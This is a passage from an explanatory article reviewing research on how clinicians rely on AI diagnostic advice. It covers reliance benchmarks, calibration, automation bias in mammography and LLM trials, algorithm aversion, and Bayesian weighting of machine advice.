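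The weight of advice also doesn't show whether a doctor was right to move towards the advice. A doctor who moves halfway towards a good estimate gets the same 0.5 as one who moves halfway towards the output of a calculator that used the wrong age for the patient. To find out whether the move was right, researchers have to compare the final estimates with what happened to the patients.

### What was the best possible result?

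Clinician A was right in 84 cases, four more than the AI alone. How good that result is depends on how well anyone could have done with the same information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing real people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice. The ideal decision-maker knows how often the person and the AI tend to be right in similar cases and uses this to choose between their answers, but still makes mistakes because the correct answer isn't known in advance.

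The method uses four scores, here with invented values for the ideal decision-maker:

| Score | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always following whichever is better overall, A or the AI | 80 |
| A's actual result | 84 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must side with the AI as often as A did | 86 |
| Ideal decision-maker with a free choice | 88 |

Combining A's judgement with the AI's could have added eight right answers to the baseline, and A achieved four of them. A lost two more by siding with the AI too rarely, in 10 of the 30 disagreements instead of the ideal 16. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. A lost the other two by siding with the AI in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. A hospital could reduce reliance loss by telling A how accurate the AI is in general. To reduce discrimination loss, it would have to help A recognise the kinds of X-ray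 on which the AI does badly.

This changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they made people overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so warning people to trust it less would have done little good.

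The benchmark can also show that the information is the problem. If the ideal decision-maker had scored 81, even perfect use of the advice would have gained A only one right answer over the baseline, and the hospital would need a different tool rather than better-trained staff. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews and found almost no room for improvement over the AI alone. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people's opinions added very little because they hardly did better than chance.

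Similarly, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that an AI's value depends on what it adds to the user's own knowledge. A highly accurate program may be almost useless to a specialist who has already noticed everything it detects. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, looked for such added value in chest X-rays. It compared five image-reading models with radiologists' written reports, using blood tests for heart problems as an independent standard. Every model contained useful information that the reports lacked, and the reports contained information that the models lacked. Combining the two could therefore improve on either alone, but this result does not show that radiologists would do better if they saw the models' output.

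Calculating the benchmark requires many cases with known outcomes. If every scan is unique, a computer can find coincidental patterns in the data and set the ideal score too high. The 2024 version also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't fit a doctor who settles on something in between.

A hospital using the benchmark would also have to assign a number to the harm from each kind of error, and the ideal level of reliance could change with those numbers. The example above treats a missed pneumonia and an unnecessary course of antibiotics as equally bad, which few doctors would accept. Zabolotnii and colleagues warn that a system with acceptable average quality can still be dangerous if its worst errors affect high-risk patients.

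### Accurate probabilities and calibrated users

Engineers call a model calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should be correct. Calibration is a property of the model, so users may still trust a calibrated model far too much or too little.

The AI in the example could be perfectly calibrated. Suppose it assigns 90% confidence to 50 of its answers and 70% to the other 50, and is right on 45 of the first group and 35 of the second. A clinician who ignores these figures and accepts 40 answers at random from each group will, on average, accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. This is exactly B's record, which has a d′ of zero even though the AI's confidence figures are accurate.

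A clinician who used only the stated certainty would accept all 50 of the 90% answers and 30 of the others, and on average 66 of those 80 would be right. Of the answers A accepted, 72 were right, so if this wasn't luck, A must have known something about the patients that the model's certainty didn't reflect. A doctor can also rely sensibly on a program whose stated certainty is inaccurate. The program may routinely report 95% certainty when it is right 70% of the time, but a doctor who has learned this can discount the figure.

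Only a study of users can show whether they will trust a model appropriately. Developers may be tempted to cite calibration results instead, because they can test a model's calibration without involving clinicians.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Most of these measures require a correct answer, which is often unavailable in medicine. Nobody can observe how a patient would have done on the other drug, and two good doctors may reasonably disagree about whether to operate on a frail 85-year-old.

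A hospital can measure how often its clinicians switch to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it, and how much weight they give its estimates. If they switched twice as often at night as during the day, the difference would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't show which shift was closer to the right level of reliance.

Another approach is to test the recommendation instead of the person. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, check whether an LLM keeps to its choice between two options as the question changes. Imagine that it recommends drug X over drug Y for a 60-year-old with high blood pressure. The tests would then run as follows:

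1. Ask the same question several times.
2. Reword it, or list drug Y first.
3. Make the case more specific, for example by adding that the patient has kidney disease.
4. Broaden it, for example to adults of any age with high blood pressure.

If the choice changes in either of the first two tests, the recommendation has no support, regardless of the LLM's stated confidence. If it changes only in the third, the support is conditional. Kidney disease may be a good reason to switch drugs, so this isn't necessarily a fault, and the doctor now knows to check for the disease before accepting the advice. A recommendation that fails only the fourth test has basic support, and one that passes all four has strong support.

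Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 choices covering 22 topics. For all seven models, independent human judges tended to agree more with recommendations that passed more tests, although the link was not statistically significant for one model. The test results also provided information missing from the models' stated certainty.

But an LLM can answer consistently, and human judges can agree with it, even when it is wrong. For example, it might underestimate heart disease in women however the doctor words the question, and judges who make the same mistake would agree with it.

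## Why do clinicians accept machine advice that is wrong?

When an LLM gives the same wrong answer in every test, the doctor is the last safeguard. Doctors often miss such errors, and the usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. This can lead to errors of commission, in which a clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by ordering a biopsy because software marked a harmless cyst. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a clinician overlooks something, such as a tumour, because the software did not mark it.

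### How a wrong suggestion takes hold

In a hypothetical case, an emergency doctor is reading a breathless man's chest X-ray. The software suggests pneumonia, but the man has a small pneumothorax, a pocket of air around the lung, at the top of his chest. The doctor would normally look over the whole image and consider several causes, but because of the suggestion she goes straight to the lower lungs and finds a greyish patch that could pass for pneumonia. The man has no fever, but some people with pneumonia don't. To rule out other causes, she would have to enlarge the image, change the contrast and go over it again, but eleven people are waiting, so she prescribes antibiotics.

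The doctor searched less, started from the software's answer, discounted the missing fever and skipped a check that would have taken time. Experiments support some of these steps better than others.

Eye-tracking gives the most direct evidence of how AI affects the way radiologists search images. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* compared readings of 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without an approved AI system. Radiologists were better at telling cancers from healthy breasts with the AI. Yet their gaze covered less of the breast, according to *Sharper screening*, a report on the same study. So the software helps partly by letting readers search less and concentrate on suspicious areas. Searching less does harm when the disease is in an area that neither the software nor the reader has picked out.

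People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, and to look for signs that confirm an answer they already have in mind. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that both tendencies affected physicians who read chest X-rays with a diagnosis already on the screen. A doctor who asks a colleague for advice has usually looked at the case first, whereas software may show its answer before the doctor has formed one. But the researchers recorded diagnoses and ratings and did not measure what the physicians looked at or thought about, so anchoring remains a possible explanation.

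An accident in one study provides some evidence on how clinicians respond when a patient's record contradicts the software's advice. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians and trainees the records of real children and asked whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. In half of the cases, software underlined behaviours relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. The record of one child, whom the researchers called River, stated that the child had autism, a sentence they had meant to remove. The software wrongly suggested that River did not have autism, and only two of the six participants who saw this suggestion made the right decision. However, three of the six who read the record without the software also got it wrong, so the groups differ by only one decision, and some people evidently overlook such a statement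 even without wrong advice.

The effort of checking may explain more. A marked spot on an image is quick to check, but Sánchez (2026) suggests in *Augmentation or erosion?* that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The X-ray experiment offers some support, since wrong advice was especially harmful when the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss things. The physicians could zoom in and adjust the contrast, but they had to think to do so.

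### False marks and missing marks

Researchers at the University of Nottingham tested both kinds of error with the same ten mammogram readers. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers judged 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked around those images slightly less with AI, pausing their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

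This change in gaze is much smaller than the fall in sensitivity, so looking less is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Some readers probably saw the tumour but assumed it was harmless because it had no mark.

The software's false marks did not cause similar harm. On healthy breasts with false marks, the readers' specificity, the share they correctly passed as normal, rose from 21% to 39%. In one of these cases, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with the software. Its marks on that image carried suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%, which may have reassured them. Readers can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but when a mark is missing, they have no prompt to examine the area.

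Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar pattern in Sweden, using a set of mammograms half of which came from women with cancer. Radiologists found 75% of the cancers with a commercial AI system and 81% without it, but they correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women with it and 67% without it. The software had made them less likely to recall women, whether or not the women had cancer.

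Less experienced readers of medical scans may find an AI's false marks harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Of the scans where the software marked a harmless spot, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without it.

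### Early experiments with simulated AI

Most of the early evidence comes from experiments that used simulated AI advice. Gaube and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine in the United States and Canada. Each participant diagnosed eight cases from an X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI model and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

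Wrong advice led to many more wrong diagnoses, and it made no significant difference whether doctors thought the advice came from a machine or a person. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from a machine, but it misled them about as often. "Automation bias" may therefore be too narrow a name, since doctors seem to have similar trouble with wrong advice from anyone who sounds competent. Participants were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so some had doubts but agreed anyway.

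Gaube and colleagues describe some physicians as susceptible because 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians accepted every wrong diagnosis they saw. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected every one. But each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, which is too few to identify who is susceptible, because luck could easily produce such groups. If every radiologist had an even chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, about 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both, close to the actual 28% for each. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible either.

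Two years later, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported even larger effects in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
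|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But these figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. If they would have rated 60% correctly on their own, for example, part of the gap would come from right suggestions helping them. In a more recent study from Milan, readers followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

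### Wrong answers from language models

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice from an LLM misleads doctors in Pakistan even when they have been trained to evaluate it and can choose whether to consult it (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

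Three physicians scored each participant's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the participant was in. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger, because only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and half of the cases in the second group contained no planted error. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower.

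Sánchez notes that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Both groups also had access to ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether doctors given the flawed advice did worse than they would have with no advice.

A planted error may be more or less convincing than one a model makes itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) therefore studied a system's own mistakes. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases chosen for their difficulty. In 140 of the 260 consultations, a "copilot" built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses while the doctor was still asking questions. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the doctor anything.

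When the copilot was wrong and the doctor could see its suggestion, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestion was hidden, the doctor still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%), so difficult cases can evidently mislead people and software in the same way. Only the difference of about 17 percentage points could be due to seeing the suggestion, and with so few consultations it was not statistically significant.

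The doctors' agreement with right suggestions rose by almost the same amount, from 64% (47 of 73) when the suggestions were hidden to 82% (73 of 89) when they were visible. So the suggestions seem to have swayed the doctors about equally whether they were right or wrong. The doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with the copilot and 62% without it. If right and wrong suggestions were equally persuasive, the copilot helped because it was right more often than wrong, not because the doctors could tell which suggestions to accept.

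The copilot would probably help less in ordinary practice, because the doctors in the study were not allowed to look anything up, with or without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the copilot. In an exploratory analysis, the doctors did slightly worse with the copilot on the easiest quarter of cases, where they had little to gain from it but could still adopt its mistakes.

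### Dermatologists who kept their own opinions

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found much less reliance. They recruited 223 dermatologists, most through a German professional association. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate. It was wrong on five of the images.

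When a dermatologist's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist switched to a wrong answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%). When the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Most of the time they kept their first opinion, and their overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Dermatologists with more years of experience relied on the AI less, and those who were generally inclined to trust technology relied on it more.

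Low reliance did not make the final answers safe. The dermatologists received wrong advice 1,115 times, and their final answer was wrong in 625 of those cases (56%). In 543 of them they had already been wrong before they saw the advice. (Küper and colleagues also counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong.)

Choudhury and colleagues contrast this result with their own pilot, in which participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. They suggest that the dermatologists' specialist knowledge may explain part of the difference. This is plausible, but the pilot did not record participants' first answers, so its result is comparable to the dermatologists' 56%, not their 14%.

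Knowledge of the subject does seem to help clinicians reject wrong advice. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* describes a survey of 50 general practitioners who assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. When the tool was right, their diagnostic accuracy rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. When it was wrong, only 10% correctly disagreed with its diagnosis, and those who knew more about dermatology were better at rejecting it. General practitioners thus gained more from correct advice than the dermatologists did, but were also more easily misled by wrong advice.

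### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can rank professions or products by comparing their headline figures.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Did participants judge the case before seeing the advice? | Source of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 25% | No | Human experts |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% after the first ten cases | No | Simulated AI |
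| Qazi and colleagues | 50% in the group with planted errors | They could choose to | ChatGPT-4o, altered by the researchers |
| Küper and colleagues | 21% | Yes | Simulated AI |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 38% | No | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini |

The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's rating, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. They could also easily check the advice, since the image was still in front of them and they only had to decide whether the lesion was benign or malignant. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had to choose among several categories. It is hard to be sure that a finding belongs in category 3 rather than category 4, so a suggested category is hard to refute even on a second look.

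Expertise helps clinicians partly because it gives them their own opinion to compare with the advice. In the autism study, when the software was wrong, trainees got none of their four decisions right, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right. When the software was right, trainees did slightly better, with 69% of their decisions correct compared with 56% for the trained clinicians. Ten decisions are far too few to establish how much training matters when the software is wrong. Worryingly, participants were about as confident with wrong suggestions as with right ones, even though Leroy and colleagues had designed the software to show the evidence behind its suggestion, sentence by sentence.

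Experience reduced the harm in mammography without removing it, and a clinician's unaided skill may itself decline after routine use of AI.

How often the advice is wrong should also matter, because people who catch a system making mistakes have reason to check it more carefully. None of these experiments varied only the error rate, so they can't show how large this effect is.

### From planted errors to ordinary practice

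Good systems are wrong much less often than the advice in these experiments, which makes the results hard to apply to a hospital.

In the Nottingham study, 14 of the 60 cases were cancers that the software had missed. But in a screening programme where four women in 1,000 have cancer, software that missed one cancer in ten would miss a cancer in only one of every 2,500 women. A radiologist might go months without seeing such a case. In an editorial reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe warns that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare.

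The setting can greatly affect how many cancers radiologists find. In the original screening of the Swedish mammograms, where cancer was rare, radiologists found 61% of the cancers. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues showed the same scans in a set where half of the women had cancer, radiologists working without AI found 81%. They also raised many more false alarms, so they were probably quicker to suspect cancer. Readers in an experiment full of planted errors may similarly become quicker to suspect the software, and would then catch a larger share of its errors than they would at work.

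Doctors who trust a more accurate system may accept a larger share of its errors but fewer errors in total. Suppose one system is wrong in 30% of 1,000 cases and doctors accept half of its wrong recommendations, or 150. If a better system is wrong in 2% of cases and doctors trust it so much that they accept 90% of its errors, they will accept 18. These invented figures show why an experiment's acceptance rate alone isn't enough to estimate how many patients will be harmed.

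Trials with real patients better show the overall effect. If radiologists often overlooked cancers because software had not marked them, more cancers should be diagnosed between screening rounds. In MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening, Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of an increase. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers they would have found without the software, if it helped them find at least as many others.

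There is less evidence of this kind for LLMs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real care that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. The researchers found no detectable difference in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and concluded that the doctors had not simply adopted what the chatbot wrote. But the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a serious mistake, because the analysis did not separate out the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

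The LLM experiments also used models that are now old. Both the Pakistani trial and the Madrid simulation used versions of GPT-4o in 2025. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, lists ChatGPT-5.1. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on cases like these, but the remaining mistakes may be on harder questions, where doctors are less able to notice them. To find out how often doctors catch such rare errors, researchers would need to follow thousands of ordinary cases and learn the correct diagnosis in each.

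## Why do clinicians reject machine advice that is right?

In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists whose first diagnosis was wrong kept it nine times out of ten when the AI's diagnosis was right.

In 1954, long before medical AI, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about people. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts in their head, and in the statistical method, a formula combines them. According to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better than the experts. The paper also reports that another team pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour in 2000 and found the formulas 10% more accurate on average. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*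 quotes a later preface in which Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of those studies favoured the clinician.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) repeats Daniel Kahneman's account that clinical psychologists met Meehl's ideas with "hostility and disbelief". Critics have since complained that formulas can't learn, dehumanise people and overlook what is particular about a case. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that most explanations of the resistance came from anecdotes, so nobody knew which of these reasons put people off.

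### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgment to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments to find out when it occurs. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

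In all five experiments, the model predicted better than people did, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it over human predictions. Of those who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than participants who had never seen it perform. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but hardly lost any in themselves after making larger ones. Seeing the model perform also made people less likely to choose it over a stranger's predictions.

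Logg and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the person's actual weight. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Participants also preferred the algorithm's advice on hit songs and romantic attraction. For romantic attraction, 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a society for the study of decision-making, had predicted that they would not.

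The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. People in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had not seen the model perform did not avoid it either. Preferences also depend on whether the alternative to the algorithm is one's own judgment or someone else's. Logg and colleagues reused one of Dietvorst and colleagues' tasks, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, without showing participants any results. Participants preferred the algorithm to another participant 88% of the time but to themselves only 66% of the time, so some apparent distrust of algorithms is really people's high opinion of their own judgment.

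Expertise made people less willing to take advice from any source. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or people. When both groups had an algorithm's advice, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the public, including about world politics.

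These findings all suggest that a working doctor will resist the software, because she is an expert who has usually formed her own opinion and has seen the software make mistakes. The palliative care clinicians in Bruun and colleagues' trial gave more weight to an algorithm than to a colleague, but they had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The aversion experiments may not apply to doctors, though, because most participants were students or online workers with a few dollars at stake, and none had to face a patient afterwards.

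Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use a flawed algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. The intensive care clinicians who gave the recommended fluids but delayed the drug were perhaps also keeping some control over the advice.

### How far should advice move a doctor?

We can say that a doctor gives advice too little weight only if we know how much it deserves. Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray and estimates a 20% chance of pneumonia. An AI system then flags the image. In tests, the system flagged 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6.

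Imagine 1,000 patients for whom she would say 20%. If her estimates are accurate, 200 of them have pneumonia, and the AI flags 120 of those. It also flags 80 of the 800 who don't. Of the 200 patients it flags, 120 have pneumonia, so she should move from 20% to 60%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line, using odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't):

new odds = own odds × likelihood ratio = (0.20 / 0.80) × 6 = 1.5

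Odds of 1.5 are a probability of 60%.

The calculation assumes that among the patients she puts at 20%, the AI flags 60% of those with pneumonia and 10% of those without, just as it does among patients in general. That could be roughly true if the AI used information she had not seen, such as a blood test. But she and the AI are looking at the same X-ray, and whatever made her say 20% may also have triggered the flag. Among these patients, the AI might instead flag 45% of those with pneumonia and 30% of those without. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.5, and she should raise her estimate to 27%. If the AI responded only to what she had already noticed, the ratio would be 1 and she should stay at 20%.

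Because of this overlap, an AI estimate above the average risk is sometimes a reason for less concern. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain abnormality. A radiologist has seen an obvious white patch and put her patient's chance of having the abnormality at 60%, and the AI gives 30%. The AI usually gives 80% when such a patch really is the abnormality, so she should lower her estimate.

### Radiologists who moved too little, and sometimes the wrong way

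Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well 227 radiologists do this. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, seeing some images alone and others with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. For each possible abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

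The AI agreed with the experts more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the experts'. Dislike of the software can't explain much of this, since only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the radiologists had combined the two opinions. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and each part can then have its own weight:

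log(new odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

Someone who combines independent opinions correctly gives full weight to both their own (d = 1) and the AI's (b = 1). The radiologists' behaviour fitted a weight of 0.88 for their own opinion and 0.26 for the AI's. The best fit also assumed that they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

With these weights, the radiologist in the pneumonia example would move from 20% to 32%. Whether she then recommends follow-up depends on how bad she considers a false alarm compared with a missed abnormality. The typical participant treated a false alarm as half as bad, which makes follow-up worthwhile once the probability exceeds one in three.

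| How she combines the opinions | New estimate | Does she recommend follow-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight, if the AI's evidence is independent of hers | 60% | Yes |
| Full weight, allowing for the shared image | 27% | No |
| The weights estimated from the experiment | 32% | No |

The clinician has moved towards the AI's answer but still rejects its advice. If the AI had independent evidence, rejecting the advice is a mistake. If it mostly repeated what she had already seen, she is right to reject it, although she has moved slightly too far towards the AI's answer.

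Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself cancel out its benefit, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, still gains something. The missing gain must come from the second mistake, and the results match that explanation, with gains in some readings almost cancelled by losses in others. In about a quarter of the readings, even a radiologist who ignored the overlap should have benefited from the AI, and the estimates moved closer to the experts' by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 22.5%, the overlap reversed the meaning of the AI's prediction, as in the example of the white patch, and the estimates moved 0.042 further away. In the remaining half, where the effect could have gone either way, they moved 0.032 further away.

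The AI's predictions did the most harm when they were uncertain. Predictions that an abnormality was very unlikely helped the radiologists, but middling probabilities made them less accurate. Persuading them to trust the AI more would therefore not be enough, because they would also give more weight to the predictions that misled them.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either the AI or a radiologist should usually decide a case alone. That conclusion depends on the AI they used, a 2019 research model that gave probabilities without marking the image, and on radiologists who had little time to become familiar with it.

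Individual results also varied considerably around these averages, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on AI recommendations, people gave the AI less weight the more confident they were in their own first opinion. This does no harm if their confidence is justified. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists and found that, among those of similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. After adjusting for this match, Martin found that less accurate radiologists also gained more.

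Other radiologists have used AI better. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) found that AI support improved experts' performance. It also reports that only two of the 11 radiologists were good judges of their own accuracy when working alone, compared with eight when they had the AI's help. A study of 11 people can't overturn a result from 227, but it does suggest that the problem depends on the task and the tool.

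### Doctors with access to GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of this kind with an LLM, run in late 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

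The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases and took its answers unchanged, it scored 92%.

The trial did not record how often a physician saw a right answer and rejected it, so this result does not prove that doctors ignore a better adviser. Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had used the model. Goh and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting may explain the gap. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts and entered the whole case, while the physicians typed whatever they liked. Some physicians may therefore never have received the advice that scored 92%. The scoring may also have favoured the LLM, which can list findings for and against three diagnoses in seconds, over a physician with ten minutes per case.

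A more recent experiment, Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation in Madrid, had more favourable results. The doctors did not have to write a prompt. When the copilot was right, their first diagnosis differed from its suggestion half as often if they could see the suggestion as if they could not. They still missed some right answers that were on the screen, but far fewer than Goh and colleagues' result might suggest.

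Veeva's *Diagnostic reasoning with customized GPT-4 model*, a registry entry for a 70-participant trial, describes a test of whether it matters when doctors see the advice. One group uses the LLM immediately, and the other tries conventional resources first.

Rejecting advice does more harm as models improve. A doctor who habitually keeps her own answer loses little if an LLM is right in 60% of the cases where they disagree, but she will make many more avoidable mistakes if it is right in 95% of them.

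### What the doctor knows and the model doesn't

Meehl described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. According to the encyclopedia entry *Paul Meehl*, the formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows that this person has just broken a leg. That fact is certain, strongly affects the outcome, and is missing from the formula. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have such clear information. Teaching notes from the University of Minnesota add that clinicians do worse when they are allowed to override a formula, presumably because they treat too many cases as exceptions.

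Doctors on a ward may more often have good reason to discount machine advice. Suppose a sepsis alert responds to a fast pulse and high blood lactate, and the doctor has just watched the patient have a seizure, which can cause both. The alert is now almost as likely without sepsis as with it, so its likelihood ratio falls towards 1. She can reasonably give the alert less weight, but not ignore it, because an infection can also cause a seizure.

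Radiologists also have useful information that the AI lacks. A cloudy area on an X-ray may be pus from pneumonia or, especially if the patient has no cough, blood from a cancer. The AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had no information about symptoms such as a cough. Giving radiologists the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the experts', so there is a case for letting them depart from the AI. However, the history made no detectable difference to how much the AI helped them, so it apparently did not make them better at telling when the AI was wrong.

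### False alarms

A doctor can also have good reason to reject most of a tool's warnings. Imagine 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. An alert goes off for 16 of those 20 and for 98 of the other 980. Its likelihood ratio is 8, better than that of the pneumonia flag, but only 16 of its 114 warnings are right. A doctor who dismissed every warning would be correct 86% of the time but would miss all 16 patients with sepsis whom the alert had caught.

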